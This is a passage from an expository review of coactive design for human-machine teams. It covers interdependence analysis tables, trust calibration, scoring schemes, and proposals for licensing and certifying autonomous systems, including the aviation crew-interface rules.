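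The weakness of this test is that a requirement specifies who has to observe what, but not how clearly or quickly they must observe it, or how often they must be right. A small, blurred picture arguably meets the observability requirement in Fong's row. Two teams could therefore start from identical tables and build systems of very different quality. Johnson and colleagues accept that choosing mechanisms is creative work, and that a creative designer could have come up with their own interface features without coactive design. They claim that the method is repeatable and supplies reasonable criteria for judging the result.

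In the evaluation of change, designers are meant to assess each mechanism in the context of the whole system as they add it, because mechanisms interfere with each other. The group found this out when it automated part of a competition task in which a robot picks up a hose, and so removed the operator's chance to check the grip. The table doesn't replace the usual tests of human factors and performance, which follow once the interdependence in the design is acceptable.

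The colours have to change as the design changes. A remote operator can't see anything until someone has built an interface, and the group rated its own operator as able to see the hose only because basic video was already working. In Fong's row, the person's yellow rating depends on a picture that the designer has yet to provide. Someone who reads a finished table years later can't tell whether a cell describes the system as built or as its designers hoped it would be, unless the raters noted which version they were rating. This could be a serious problem for a certifier, and a date and version number on each rating would largely solve it.

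### Later versions

The 2014 article left out many caveats to keep the method simple, and promised a set of principles for applying it. Johnson, Vignati and Duran presented such principles in a 2018 paper for NATO. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), also from IHMC, builds on two of them. One is that designers should treat all work as joint work, even if one party may end up doing it alone. The other is that they should describe the work separately from the team that will do it and the strategy the team will follow.

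The 2022 paper turns these principles into a structure that software can run, called a joint activity graph. Each activity in the graph has five parts, written *J*, *s*, *I*, *O* and *B*. *J* is the set of smaller activities it contains, each of which is a graph of the same kind. *I* and *O* are its inputs and outputs. *B* is a set of bindings, which record where each piece of data comes from and where it goes. The synthesis function, *s*, is a rule for combining the results of the smaller activities. For example, going to lunch consists of eating and paying. If *s* is "and", lunch succeeds only when both do. If *s* is "or", eating without paying also counts as success.

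The table shows that two parties could each judge an obstacle, but it has no place for a rule about what to do when they disagree. The synthesis function fills this gap. In a graph, both parties could produce their own answers for the same activity, and the designer would have to specify how to combine them. The robot could drive on if either party thinks the way is clear ("or"), or only if both do ("and"). In Austin, the agent's "No" would not have been enough to release the car under an "and" rule if the car's own cameras still indicated active signals.

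The bindings help software decide which teammates need which information. Information is relevant to an activity when the activity is under way and the information matches one of its inputs, or an input of an earlier activity whose results it uses. Suppose a drone is following a route that it planned from a list of obstacles. News of another obstacle is relevant to the drone, even though the only input to following a route is the route. A program called an engine tracks who is taking part in each activity, so it can send the news only to the teammates who need it. In the 2014 method, designers have to work out these needs by hand for every relationship.

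The IHMC group tested the graphs on a version of capture the flag, in which drones tried to steal the other side's flag and could carry immobile smart mines into position. The group used the same graph to run teams of 5 to 23 machines in simulation and smaller games with real hardware. Teams in which each machine made its own decisions did at least as well as centrally controlled teams, and coped better with lost members and broken communications.

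One failure in these games shows why evaluation of change matters. The designers had let drones change their priorities freely. When one drone was knocked out on its way to the flag, another took over while still carrying a mine. It couldn't pick up the flag while holding the mine, but it kept trying. The designers had to add a procedure for finishing or abandoning the old activity before starting the new one.

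These games are good evidence that the formalism works for machines. But all the players were drones and mines, so the games don't show whether people can work well with it. The engine can present its proposals through a user interface, where people could accept, reject or counter them. The graph also leaves out the team on purpose, so designers still need something like the coloured cells to record who is good at what.

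Tai (2021), in *Coactive Design in Systems Engineering*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, fitted the existing interdependence analysis table into the process by which large organisations develop equipment. Engineers use the table to generate interdependence requirements, verify the system's performance against them, and validate the solution against established workflows. This places the table's contents among the requirements that engineers already have to test. Tai demonstrated the process on a search and rescue case using diagrams from the US Department of Defense's architecture framework, and recommended that those diagrams show robots as participants in an operation. The demonstration doesn't show whether the process leads to better rescue teams.

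Tai also suggested using categories that don't rely on colour, to help readers who can't tell red from green, and stating the specification for each capacity. If the table said "lift 70 pounds" instead of "lift", for example, an engineer could check an orange cell by weighing the load. Other researchers have added trust ratings to the table or replaced its colours with numbers.

### Whether two analysts would agree

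Experts assign the colours by judgement, and the definitions leave plenty of room for disagreement. Yellow covers every degree of reliability short of perfection. Read literally, this definition would mean that no person or machine is ever green, so each analyst has to decide how much reliability is enough for green. One analyst might colour a robot that succeeds 98% of the time green, while another might colour it yellow and derive requirements for human help.

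No published study appears to have compared analysts' independent ratings of the same system using the table. This gap is significant because Johnson and colleagues present the method as repeatable but show only that their own team could use it.

The nearest evidence comes from Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*. Jonker, one of the originators of coactive design, and her two co-authors tested a version of the table with added trust-related ratings, first in interviews with two pairs of researchers and then in a focus group of two firefighters and three researchers. The focus group planned how a firefighter and a robot called Rob would search a burning building that people could not enter. They had to rate who could plan Rob's route, move, scan the rooms and interpret the scans.

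The participants had trouble before they reached the ratings. They raised the definition of roles 23 times and the definition of subtasks 11 times. Their main difficulty was how to classify a firefighter steering the robot, Rob, from a tablet. One participant thought the human and the robot were performing jointly, while another thought it sounded more like human support. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest splitting "move" into deciding where to go, which either party can do, and physically going there, which only Rob can do. This split would probably have settled the disagreement, but it also shows how much the roles depend on where an analyst divides the work. The researchers conclude that interpreting roles and subtasks can be "challenging and subjective".

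The group finished the table, and one participant said that everyone agreed with the final result. Because they reached it through discussion, it doesn't show that five people working separately would have produced the same table. The study reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but this measures how consistently two readers sorted the participants' comments into themes, not agreement on the ratings in the table.

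A study of nine people using a modified table can't show how often practising engineers would disagree about the original. The confusion about roles probably carries over, since users of both versions must decide who is performing and who is supporting. The table can still be useful when people disagree about its colours. Four of the five people in the study's focus group said that it helps with planning, and one valued it as a way to start a discussion. Such a discussion might reveal, for example, that a firefighter and an engineer mean different things by "support". The colours matter more to a certifier, who reads the table without having heard the discussion.

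A proper test would give several analysts the same system and test data, then compare both the colours they assign and the requirements they derive. Disagreement over yellow and green wouldn't matter much if the analysts all still concluded that the operator needs to see the obstacle.

### Large teams

The table grows quickly with the number of participants. If each of *n* participants takes a turn as performer while the others are possible supporters, every capacity needs *n*² cells, which is 4 for a person and a robot, 25 for a team of five, and 529 for a team of 23. The number of possible arrangements grows faster, because any combination of the others could support each performer. Each capacity has *n* × 2ⁿ⁻¹ arrangements, or 80 for a team of five and over 96 million for a team of 23.

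Designers can reduce these numbers by letting one column stand for a role, so that twenty identical drones take up one column. This works well if the members of a group are interchangeable, but less well if one drone has a flat battery or one operator is new to the job.

Filling in the table can be tiring even for a small team. An early version of Centeio Jorge and colleagues' table had 24 cells for every task and overwhelmed the researchers who tried it. The original table would need only four for the same team, so most of the cells came from the added ratings. Centeio Jorge and colleagues later shortened their table by assuming that a party can support a task if the two can perform it jointly, although they would have preferred to rate support separately. They suggest that a guided conversation might be an easier way to collect the information than a grid.

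The table is also limited because it treats each row separately, although people have to do the work all at once. An operator may be a suitable supporter in twenty rows and still be unable to help with more than one or two at a time. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they do not directly address the overhead of joint activity. Centeio Jorge and colleagues prepared an additional table for factors such as workload, but their participants thought the figures would be very hard to obtain for real situations. Even the workload of chopping ten potatoes is hard to quantify. For a remote agent who serves dozens of cars, total workload could matter more than any single cell.

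The research institute SRI wants to automate coactive design. According to its *Designing better human-machine teams*, coactive design by hand "struggles to scale" because designers can't process all the variables that affect a large team. SRI instead uses a large language model to propose team structures and assign tasks under a doctrine shared by every person and machine in the team, then runs simulations to search for the structures most likely to succeed. The researchers added the doctrine because they found that language models on their own tended to produce teams with poor observability and directability. They have military planning and air traffic control in mind.

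SRI has a provisional patent application on this work and ran its user study with its own staff, so its claim to have found a better way needs independent testing. Its complaint about scale is sound, as the arithmetic shows. But a computer that searches thousands of possible teams still needs estimates of what each person and machine can do, and how reliably. Analysts now record these same judgements as colours, and if the judgements are poor, the simulation will choose the wrong team.

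## The theoretical case that interdependence supports trust

The colours in an interdependence analysis table rate what people and machines can do, but they don't show whether an operator will believe in those abilities once the system is running. In their 2021 book chapter *The Role of Interdependence in Trust*, Johnson and Bradshaw argue that designing for interdependence also helps people trust machines to the right extent.

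### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Trust concerns a particular party doing a particular thing in a particular way.
2. To calibrate trust of this kind, a person needs experience of that party doing that thing in that way.
3. Working interdependently gives people this experience.
4. Designing for interdependence therefore helps people to calibrate their trust.

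The first premise is easy to accept. Someone may trust a robot to carry boxes across a warehouse but not up a ramp, or trust it to arrive but not to keep clear of people on the way. A single rating of "trust in the robot" would blend these judgements. Philosophers often describe trust similarly. In *Trust your MUM*, a paper about an uncrewed underwater vehicle, Schmitz and Braun (2025) write it as a three-place relation, *T*(*A*₁, *A*₂, *Φ*), in which agent *A*₁ trusts agent *A*₂ with task *Φ*. The description of the task can include the "particular way" it is done.

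Trust isn't symmetric, so an operator can trust a machine built to double-check everything the operator does. It isn't transitive either. A passenger may trust the remote agent, and the agent may trust the car's software, without the passenger trusting the software.

Coactive design enters the argument at the third premise. The operator of a machine that works alone sees little except the result. Fong's robot, by contrast, sent its operator a question whenever its assessment of an obstacle was uncertain. An operator who has answered fifty questions about tall grass knows that the robot assesses tall grass poorly, and can plan a route around it.

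But working together is informative only if people learn the results. A remote agent who answers hundreds of prompts but never learns what the cars did next gains almost no evidence about whether to trust them, despite the practice.

Rare failures are a bigger problem. Suppose an operator watches a car handle 100 school buses without a mistake. A car that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing this (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the operator can't confidently rule out a 3% failure rate. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 error-free encounters. For dangerous and unusual events, the second premise requires more experience than one person is likely to get. Operators would also need test results or some understanding of why the machine fails.

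### The model of trust behind it

Johnson and Bradshaw build on a model from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) proposed it in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* to explain why one person at work trusts another. In the model, the truster judges the other person's ability, benevolence (wanting to do the truster good) and integrity (keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable). People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters before they know anything about the other person.

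The model separates trust, which is a willingness to take a risk, from taking the risk. Whether someone takes it depends on how much they trust the other party and how risky the situation seems. The outcome then affects how they judge the other party next time. Johnson and Bradshaw's argument depends on this feedback, because it is how experience changes trust.

Johnson and Bradshaw extend the model with several factors that bear on the decision to rely on someone:

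- **Risk and reward.** The original model has risk only. A fire officer might send an unproven robot into a burning building to look for a child, but not to fetch a hose. The officer's opinion of the robot is the same in both cases, while the possible gain is very different.
- **Activity context.** The same driver may hand over to the same software on an empty road and take the wheel back in fog.
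- **Alternatives.** A marine biologist who wants samples from under Arctic ice may have no choice but to send an autonomous vehicle, however doubtful its record. Mayer and colleagues had already noted that people without alternatives may cooperate with someone they don't trust.
- **Preference.** Some people simply like to do a job themselves, even when they think the machine would do it well.

With these additions, observers cannot infer an operator's trust from behaviour alone. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the US National Academies, cites earlier research which found that trust is only one of many influences, including self-confidence, on whether people rely on automation. An operator with perfectly calibrated trust could therefore still rely on the machine too much, perhaps because they have several other alarms to deal with.

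The extended model is more realistic than the original but harder to prove wrong. If an operator ignores a good recommendation, a researcher can attribute this to low trust, high risk, an awkward context, a better alternative or preference. Unless the researcher measures these separately in advance, the model can explain almost any result after the fact.

### Putting trust into the table

Johnson and Bradshaw also add trust ratings to the interdependence analysis table, alongside the ratings for capacity. Designers can manage trust by comparing the two. If a robot is good at climbing stairs but its operator doesn't trust it to, a better climbing algorithm won't help much. The operator may need to see where the robot is about to put its feet, or to be able to stop it halfway. If the operator trusts a robot that often falls, the designers need to make its limits more visible or improve the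 robot.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues criticize this version for rating trust only in the performer, although a performer who accepts help is also trusting the supporter. It also treats trust as one quantity, which they think is hard to assess and update. Their own framework, Interdependence and Trust Analysis (ITA), replaces the single rating with separate judgments of whether the party can do the task, whether it will, and whether external factors, such as permissions and resources, allow it.

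The analyst answers each question for the person working alone, the machine working alone and the two working jointly. That makes nine ticks or crosses for each task, and a single cross rules out the option it belongs to. The worked example is a person and a kitchen robot making fries:

| Task | Constraint | Arrangements left |
|---|---|---|
| Wash | None | All |
| Peel | The person doesn't want to peel alone | Machine alone or with support, or both jointly |
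| Chop | The machine may not hold a knife | Person alone |
| Fry | The person doesn't know how, and is afraid of burns | Machine alone |

ITA leaves the choice among the remaining arrangements to the designer.

The framework adds that willingness depends on the role as well as the task. A worker may be happy to carry a light box alone and unwilling to carry it with a robot, but glad of the robot's help when the box is heavy. A designer using a table that recorded only capacity would miss this, and might annoy workers by assigning the robot to help with light boxes.

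The separate answers also show what kind of fix is needed. A robot that can't chop needs better engineering, whereas one that isn't allowed to chop needs a change in the rules or, if it may hold a knife only when nobody is near, an empty kitchen. Teammates who fill in the table separately can find out where their beliefs about each other differ. The machine can also use a version of the table, for instance to decide which person to ask for help. Centeio Jorge and colleagues call a machine's beliefs about its human partners "artificial trust".

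ITA loses some information in return. Its shortcut of inferring support from joint performance is too strict for the frying task, because someone who can't fry potatoes may still be able to notice smoke and switch off the hob. In an earlier version of the exercise, the person was afraid of frying and didn't know how, but could help. The larger table used then could record this, but the shorter one can't, even though a safety engineer would want to keep a helper who watches for trouble.

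Ticks and crosses also remove the yellow category. A robot that burns one batch in ten has to count as either able or unable, and two people in the focus group wanted finer answers. Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge that the table cannot show how sure the analyst is of a cell, and that it leaves out risk because risk is hard to calculate. That omission matters because Mayer and colleagues hold that trust is needed only in risky situations. ITA is better described as an analysis of trustworthiness. It may well help people develop appropriate trust, as its developers hope, but their study collected opinions about the table and did not measure anyone's trust before and after using it.

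### The ladder of trust

In 2024, researchers working on function allocation instead converted the colours into numbers. Their "ladder of trust" scores green as 3, yellow as 2, orange as 1 and red as 0. They were interested in teams where the lead shifts between a person and a machine, so the allocation has to change during the work. Software can compare the scores as conditions change and move a function away from a teammate whose score has dropped.

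The trouble starts when someone adds the scores up. Suppose an engineer rates two driverless cars on the capacities they need at a school bus:

| Capacity | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Spot the bus | Green, 3 | Yellow, 2 |
| Read its signals | Green, 3 | Yellow, 2 |
| Stay stopped until the signals go off | Red, 0 | Yellow, 2 |
| **Total** | **6** | **6** |

The cars tie, and a pass mark of 5 would let both through. But car A spots every bus, reads every signal, and then drives off anyway, so it never gets all three steps right. If yellow means 90% reliable and the failures are independent, car B gets all three right about 73% of the time (0.9³), which isn't good enough for a school bus either.

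A second problem is that the scores are ordinal. They rank the colours without measuring the distance between them, so the engineer could express the same judgements by replacing 3, 2, 1 and 0 with 4, 3, 1 and 0. Car A would then get 8 and car B 9. With 5, 2, 1 and 0, car A would get 10 and car B 6. The ranking reverses even though the engineer's opinion of each car hasn't changed.

Comparing totals avoids this problem only when, for each colour, the winner has at least as many cells of that colour or better as the loser. For example, a car with two greens and a yellow beats a car with one green and two yellows whichever numbers the engineer picks, as long as better colours get higher numbers. Even then, adding treats every row as equally important, and spotting the bus may matter much more than another capacity in the table.

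Adding a performer's score to a supporter's is worse, because the colours mean different things in the two columns. An orange performer with an orange supporter scores 2, and so does a yellow performer with a red supporter. But the first pair can do the work only together, while in the second the performer can usually do it alone and the supporter can't help when it fails.

Some uses of the scores are valid. If a car's score for reading signals falls from 3 to 2 when its camera gets dirty, that is a real warning, and it doesn't require adding scores together. Taking the lowest score in a column also works, since it doesn't depend on the spacing between scores. Here the lowest scores are 0 for car A and 2 for car B, which is the right order for a job where every step has to succeed. This method ignores everything except the weakest row, so it suits a first screening better than a final choice.

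Each level on the scale rates competence, so the score does not measure trust. The operator may have a quite different opinion of the machine.

### Whether visibility calibrates trust or only raises it

Johnson and Bradshaw's conclusion is about calibrating trust, so a good design should sometimes lower it. Suppose operators accept 70% of a system's recommendations, whether right or wrong. If a new display leads them to accept 90% of both, they trust the system more but judge it no better. If they instead accept 90% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones, the display has helped them tell the two apart. Researchers who measured only average trust could report a success in either case.

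Hannibal and Weiss (2022), in *Exploring the Situated Vulnerabilities of Robots for Interpersonal Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, observe that the practical value of trust research rests on an assumption that people will accept and work more with robots they trust. This assumption gives anyone who wants to sell robots a stronger reason to raise trust than to calibrate it. Calibration is also an open problem well beyond coactive design. Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to interdependence*, compare research on human-robot interaction with game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. The two fields developed theories of trust more or less separately for over thirty years, and both have struggled with over-trust and calibration.

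Whether observability helps probably depends on what the operator can observe. A smooth animation of a robot's plan may make a bad plan look competent. Schmitz and Braun suggest that a system could give operators a measure of confidence in its own capabilities and advise them which tasks they can reasonably rely on it to do. This is closer to what operators need to calibrate their trust, provided the measure is accurate. If a car reports 95% confidence in judgements that are right 80% of the time, an operator who believes the figure will rely on the car too much.

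Directability can mislead people as well. The prospective operators whom Schmitz and Braun interviewed were more willing to delegate control when they kept a sense of personal agency, even if they would have no means of intervening. A stop button could give an operator that sense even when the vehicle is under the ice and out of range.

Predictable behaviour does not always earn trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. The boss is predictable, and for that reason nobody will risk bringing bad news. A robot that always fails at heavy doors is predictable in the same way, so its operator can be well calibrated about those doors and still not trust the robot to open them. This supports the coactive argument as a claim about calibration, but counts against it as a claim that trust will increase.

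The definition of trust poses a deeper difficulty. Mayer and colleagues define it as a willingness to be vulnerable "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Johnson and Bradshaw leave these words out when they quote the definition. The words are a problem for their argument because observability is an ability to monitor and directability is an ability to control. Under the full definition, an operator who can watch a robot closely and stop it at any moment has less need to trust it. Mayer and colleagues make the same point about self-directed work teams, where trust has to replace supervision because managers can't observe everyone directly.

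Coactive design might therefore work partly by replacing trust. This could improve safety, since a working stop button protects people better than a feeling that nobody will need it. Johnson and Bradshaw could also reply that monitoring is never complete, and that what an operator learns while watching a machine is useful when the operator looks away.

Working with a robot teaches operators about it, but it is uncertain how far that learning applies when the robot works alone. The argument's first premise is that trust concerns a party doing something in a particular way. An operator who has always helped a robot past difficult obstacles has learned how well the two of them manage together. If the radio link fails and the robot has to carry on alone, it is doing the task in a different way, with which the operator has much less experience. Designers who rely on this argument would also need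 to let operators see the robot work without help, preferably where mistakes would do no harm.

### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Some philosophers would reject the argument's first premise when the "party" is a machine. In the relation *T*(*A*₁, *A*₂, *Φ*), both *A*s are agents, and the standard case is trust between two people. Mayer and colleagues likewise apply their definition to a party that the trusting person perceives as acting with volition. A robot can have ability, but it is much less clear whether it can have benevolence, which involves wanting someone's good, or integrity, which involves holding principles.

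Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that artificial intelligence fails the usual requirements for trust because it has no emotions and can't be held responsible for what it does. In his view, what people call rational trust in such a system is really reliance. Pepijn Al similarly concluded in 2023 that we shouldn't apply the notions of trust and trustworthiness to our relations with AI. For engineering purposes, though, most of Johnson and Bradshaw's argument still holds if "reliance" replaces "trust", since people can calibrate their reliance on a bridge or a brake.

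Schmitz and Braun defend using the language of trust for autonomous systems. They leave open whether a machine truly acts, and argue that autonomous systems have effects close enough to those of human action for similar ethical standards to apply. This is not fully convincing, because a falling tree can do the same damage as a careless driver and nobody holds the tree to a driver's standards. Their better argument is based on how people and autonomous systems work together. Many writers see trust as a precondition for efficient cooperation, and an operator who delegates a task to a machine and depends on the result is doing something very like cooperating.

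They then replace the human qualities with three they think a machine can have. Reliability is the machine's disposition to perform its assigned task, and competence is its ability to do that task well. Normative backing means it performs the task in line with the aims of the person relying on it. In their terms, a language model that always answers but sometimes makes things up is reliable but not very competent. A ship that navigates perfectly while harvesting its users' data is reliable and competent but lacks normative backing. Trust is well-founded when the trusting person correctly tracks all three qualities, and unfounded when it lacks that basis.

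Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp offer another reply, which explains trustworthiness through obligations. They argue that a machine's function can supply the relevant norms, much as a heart's function determines what counts as a good heart. A lifting robot that drops patients fails by the standard its function sets, whether or not it has desires. This account doesn't require machines to have feelings, but it leaves open who decided what the machine is for and whether the operator would agree.

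ITA goes furthest in treating machines like people, because its "will" column applies to both. Centeio Jorge and colleagues regard every team member as an agent with intentions that can choose among possible actions. An engineer who finds this far-fetched can read a machine's "will" as its priorities, without having to settle whether the machine wants anything. For example, a drone may be able and permitted to carry a message, but if its software puts returning to base first when the battery is low, it gets a cross under "will".

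Hannibal and Weiss treat interpersonal trust in robots as an event and recommend studying the robot's vulnerabilities. Mayer and colleagues place the vulnerability in the person who trusts. The relationship looks more mutual if the robot also has weak points, and an operator who knows what can go wrong with it can better judge when to depend on it. Whether these weak points count as the kind of vulnerability that matters for trust is as disputable as whether a robot's priorities count as a will.

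Engineers can test a machine for integrity, in the sense of keeping to rules that the operator accepts. It makes more sense to attribute benevolence to the company that chose the machine's priorities, and several of the people Schmitz and Braun interviewed did extend their requirements to suppliers and service providers.

This division exposes a gap in Johnson and Bradshaw's third premise. An operator can learn a lot about a machine's competence by working with it, but rather little about its normative backing. Suppose a company saves on staff by setting its cars to request help only when their confidence is very low. The remote agents will see every request the cars make, but they won't see the cases where a car should have requested help and didn't.

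## The proposal to use team design as support for certification

An operator can't see when a car should have asked for help but didn't, whereas a certifier can demand the logs. A certifier could also demand the designers' record of how operator and machine rely on each other, but hardly anyone has proposed this. Research on coactive design mostly concerns performance and trust, and coactive design rarely comes up in work on certifying human-machine teams. Apart from one American defence study, the link between coactive design and certification is inferred from separate bodies of work.

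### The defence proposal

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit organisation that advises the US Department of Defense, published *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016). The study proposes licensing autonomous systems much as a state licenses drivers, because no test programme can cover every situation in which such a system will have to make a decision. A driving licence permits its holder to drive certain vehicles for certain purposes, based on evidence such as a road test, but it doesn't prove that the holder will never crash. A licence for an autonomous system would likewise cover stated missions, environments and ways of operating, and the licensee would often be a person and a machine together.

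An authority could extend the licence in stages. A reconnaissance drone that performs poorly in wind might first get a licence for light winds over flat ground, then for stronger winds or for terrain with obstacles, but not yet for both at once. The authority might also license ways of working together in stages, approving a mode in which the operator steers long before one in which the machine plans its own route and reports information without being asked.

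To earn a licence, developers would write dependability cases, which extend the safety case to security, reliability and performance. These cases need test results, and testers need a standard of correct behaviour to compare the results with. Tate and colleagues use the term "normative oracle" for this standard and the method of scoring against it. An oracle can be much simpler than the system being tested. For example, recognising that a vehicle has got stuck is much easier than choosing a path across rough ground.

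Collaboration is harder to score, because ordinary requirements rarely specify what a good exchange between operator and machine looks like. The main report calls coactive design "particularly well suited" to developing systems for licensing. According to an appendix in the companion volume, this is because designers who use the method have to specify when each party gives commands, requests information or volunteers it, and testers can turn those specifications into oracles. For the car in Austin, one oracle might be that the car stays stopped whenever an agent's answer contradicts its camera data. A tester could then give the car a few hundred wrong answers and count how often it moves.

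In the appendix, Tate and colleagues also make the more ambitious claim that a well-ordered, documented design process "should greatly help our confidence in licensing a system", at first and after changes. They offer no data for this, and designers can document a bad design as carefully as a good one. The part about changes is easier to defend. A new requirement can undermine dependability cases that the authority has already accepted, so engineers have to redo the licensing work as well as the design. An interdependence table would help them find what to retest. If a manufacturer replaces a camera, for example, engineers would have to recheck every row in which a remote agent relies on its picture.

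According to the appendix, coactive design gives evaluators criteria but no metrics, and it makes testing harder because it adds ways to do the same job. If either party can perform each of ten tasks, there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) ways to divide the work. Remote control and full autonomy both involve little interaction, so the systems between them, where coactive design has the most to offer, are also the hardest to validate. Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Pennsylvania State University, similarly says in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* that an interdependent system is harder to design than an independent one.

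*Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019), a two-page summary of the approach, keeps the idea of licensing teams but doesn't mention coactive design. It suggests that authorities might sometimes certify only particular combinations of people and systems. Tai's thesis came close to the proposal by making interdependence requirements something for engineers to verify, though it was about systems engineering rather than certification. Nobody appears to have published a comparable proposal for civil aviation or shipping.

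### Certifiable trust

*Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) is the most developed proposal on trust and certification, but it does not use coactive design. Its title comes from a 2010 US Air Force strategy, which described methods for establishing such trust as the "single greatest technological barrier" to gaining the advantages of autonomy. Lyons and Clark work at the Air Force Research Laboratory, which commissioned the IDA study that their article mentions as a related approach.

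The proposal starts from the problem that software that learns and adapts in use doesn't fit existing standards and testing practice. Some aviation and military standards imply that safety-critical software must always give the same output for the same input, and engineers usually test each component by itself before they test the whole. Testing adaptive software exhaustively would cost too much, but the certifier still has to argue that the system will always behave as intended.

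Lyons and colleagues propose to verify a system's trustworthiness through transparency, by which they mean communication that gives people and machines a shared awareness of the situation and of each other's intentions. They break it down into several factors:

| Factor | What people should understand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The machine's purpose, priorities and style of interaction | Whether it will interrupt a task to reduce a risk |
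| Task | Its goals, progress and mistakes | A satnav that shows the route and announces "recalculating" |
| Analysis | How it reaches a decision and why it might be wrong | The reasons behind a recommendation |
| Environment | What it can sense and how conditions limit it | A warning about roadworks ahead |
| Teamwork | Who is responsible for what | A message that it is safe to take over |

The framework has a sixth factor, the state of the human, but the article doesn't develop it. Designers, testers and users need different things from each of the other factors. For teamwork, a designer should be able to trace every handover of control to a sensor input, while a tester checks that handovers happen at sensible moments in many scenarios. The user needs to know when taking over is safe.

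The timing of a message meant to restore trust matters as well as its content. The article describes an experiment in which a robot made mistakes while guiding people through a virtual building. When an emergency came next, people tended not to follow the robot to the exit. An apology or explanation straight after the mistake made no difference, but the same words just before the person had to choose whether to follow restored trust completely. This is a warning for certifiers, because the well-timed message raised trust even though the robot navigated no better than before.

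The second half of the proposal is to validate trustworthiness through scenario-based training. Operators work with the machine in situations that become harder as they improve, while trainers gradually withdraw hints and explanations. Some scenarios have poor communication links, and others give the machine conflicting goals, faulty sensor readings or tasks it does badly. Operators learn the machine's limits, and testers can watch how it behaves near them.

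Neither half of the proposal fully matches its label. Transparency makes verification possible, but someone still has to check what it reveals, because a transparent machine can still run a bad algorithm. Training changes the operator. If 20 operators handle a failure well after a week of scenarios, the result applies to operators who have had that training, and an authority that relied on it would have to make the training a condition of the certificate. Lyons and colleagues also don't set a pass mark or try the procedure on a real system.

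Their transparency factors cover much of what coactive design calls observability and predictability, mainly by helping the human observe and predict the machine. They give less coverage to how the human changes what the machine does. A coactive table would add that, along with a reason for each piece of information on the screen.

### What has followed since 2017

Progress on measurement has been slow. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for its testers, acknowledges that the department's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming are not yet comprehensive or mature. A tester who wanted to certify trust would therefore still have to choose what to measure.

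The Royal Navy traditionally treats a ship's safety as two separate matters. Equipment authorities use a safety case to argue that the equipment is "safe to operate", while training authorities and commanding officers make sure that people "operate safely". Britain treats road safety the same way, with an annual inspection for the car and a licence for the driver. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2024) argue in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* that this split no longer works when software takes over decisions that the crew used to make. Training authorities know how to examine sailors but don't know how to examine training data, and equipment authorities can't assess a learned model the way they assess conventional software.

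They propose a third kind of assurance, "safe to operate itself safely", which specialists in data and AI would handle. When the paper appeared, they were still testing the idea through interviews. Unlike coactive design, their proposal adds an examination of the machine's decisions and leaves the relationship between crew and machine mostly unchanged. But one finding from their interviews supports early work on interdependence. Developers of autonomous ships and cars had often assumed that nobody would need manual control, left out the interfaces for it, and then had to add them later or abandon their trials.

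### What the aviation rules require

Civil aviation already has rules about how equipment and crew should work together. A new type of aircraft needs a type certificate, the authority's approval of its design, before anyone can fly it. The US rules are in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), and Part 25 covers large aeroplanes. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly by NASA researchers, explains how these rules apply to human-machine teams in electric aircraft that take off vertically.

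Section 25.1302 covers equipment that the flight crew uses. Controls and displays must be clear, unambiguous and accessible, and the crew must be able to tell what effects their actions have. The equipment's behavior must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the crew must be able to intervene in a way appropriate to the task. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help a competent crew recover from mistakes they can be expected to make in good faith.

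Section 25.1309 deals with equipment failure. Designers must limit how often systems enter states that could lead to the loss of the aircraft, and must alert the crew to such failures so that it can act. To show that a design complies, engineers commonly follow ARP4761A, a safety assessment guide from SAE International. Analysts list the ways each function could fail, then describe the expected crew response and the effect on the crew, the other occupants and the aircraft.

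The crew's expected response can determine how serious a failure looks. A display failure may be minor if the pilots will switch to another display, but disastrous if they won't notice that the picture has frozen. Assumptions about the crew's response usually come from a separate human factors team and can be wrong. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, authorities asked SAE's committees on safety assessment and human factors to address the problem. According to Neogi and colleagues, the industry still has no agreed document on how to validate these assumptions or what evidence is needed to support them, although an SAE subcommittee has started drafting reports.

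Analysing assumed crew responses is probably the best opportunity for coactive design in civil certification. A response such as "the pilot notices the frozen display and switches to the other" contains several hidden requirements. The pilot must be able to see that the picture has frozen, know what the second display will show, and have a switch within reach. An interdependence table would identify these requirements before anyone built the cockpit. Simulator trials would still have to show that pilots respond as the analysts expect.

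### How the rules compare with OPD

The wording of 25.1302 is strikingly close to the OPD that Johnson and colleagues require.

| | Aviation rules | Coactive design also covers |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Clear displays, awareness of the effects of one's actions, alerts about failures | What the machine can observe about the crew |
| Predictability | Equipment behaves in a "predictable and unambiguous" way | Whether the machine can anticipate the crew |
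| Directability | The crew can intervene in a manner appropriate to the task | How the machine may warn, advise or restrain the crew |

The main difference is that the rules describe a mostly one-way relationship between pilot and aircraft. Neogi and colleagues point out that the rules implicitly treat the aircraft as a tool of pilots who are responsible for its safety. An autonomous teammate, unlike a tool, may have to detect whether the pilot is paying attention. The rule on crew errors comes closest to a two-way relationship, because equipment that helps a pilot recover from a mistake often has to detect the mistake first.

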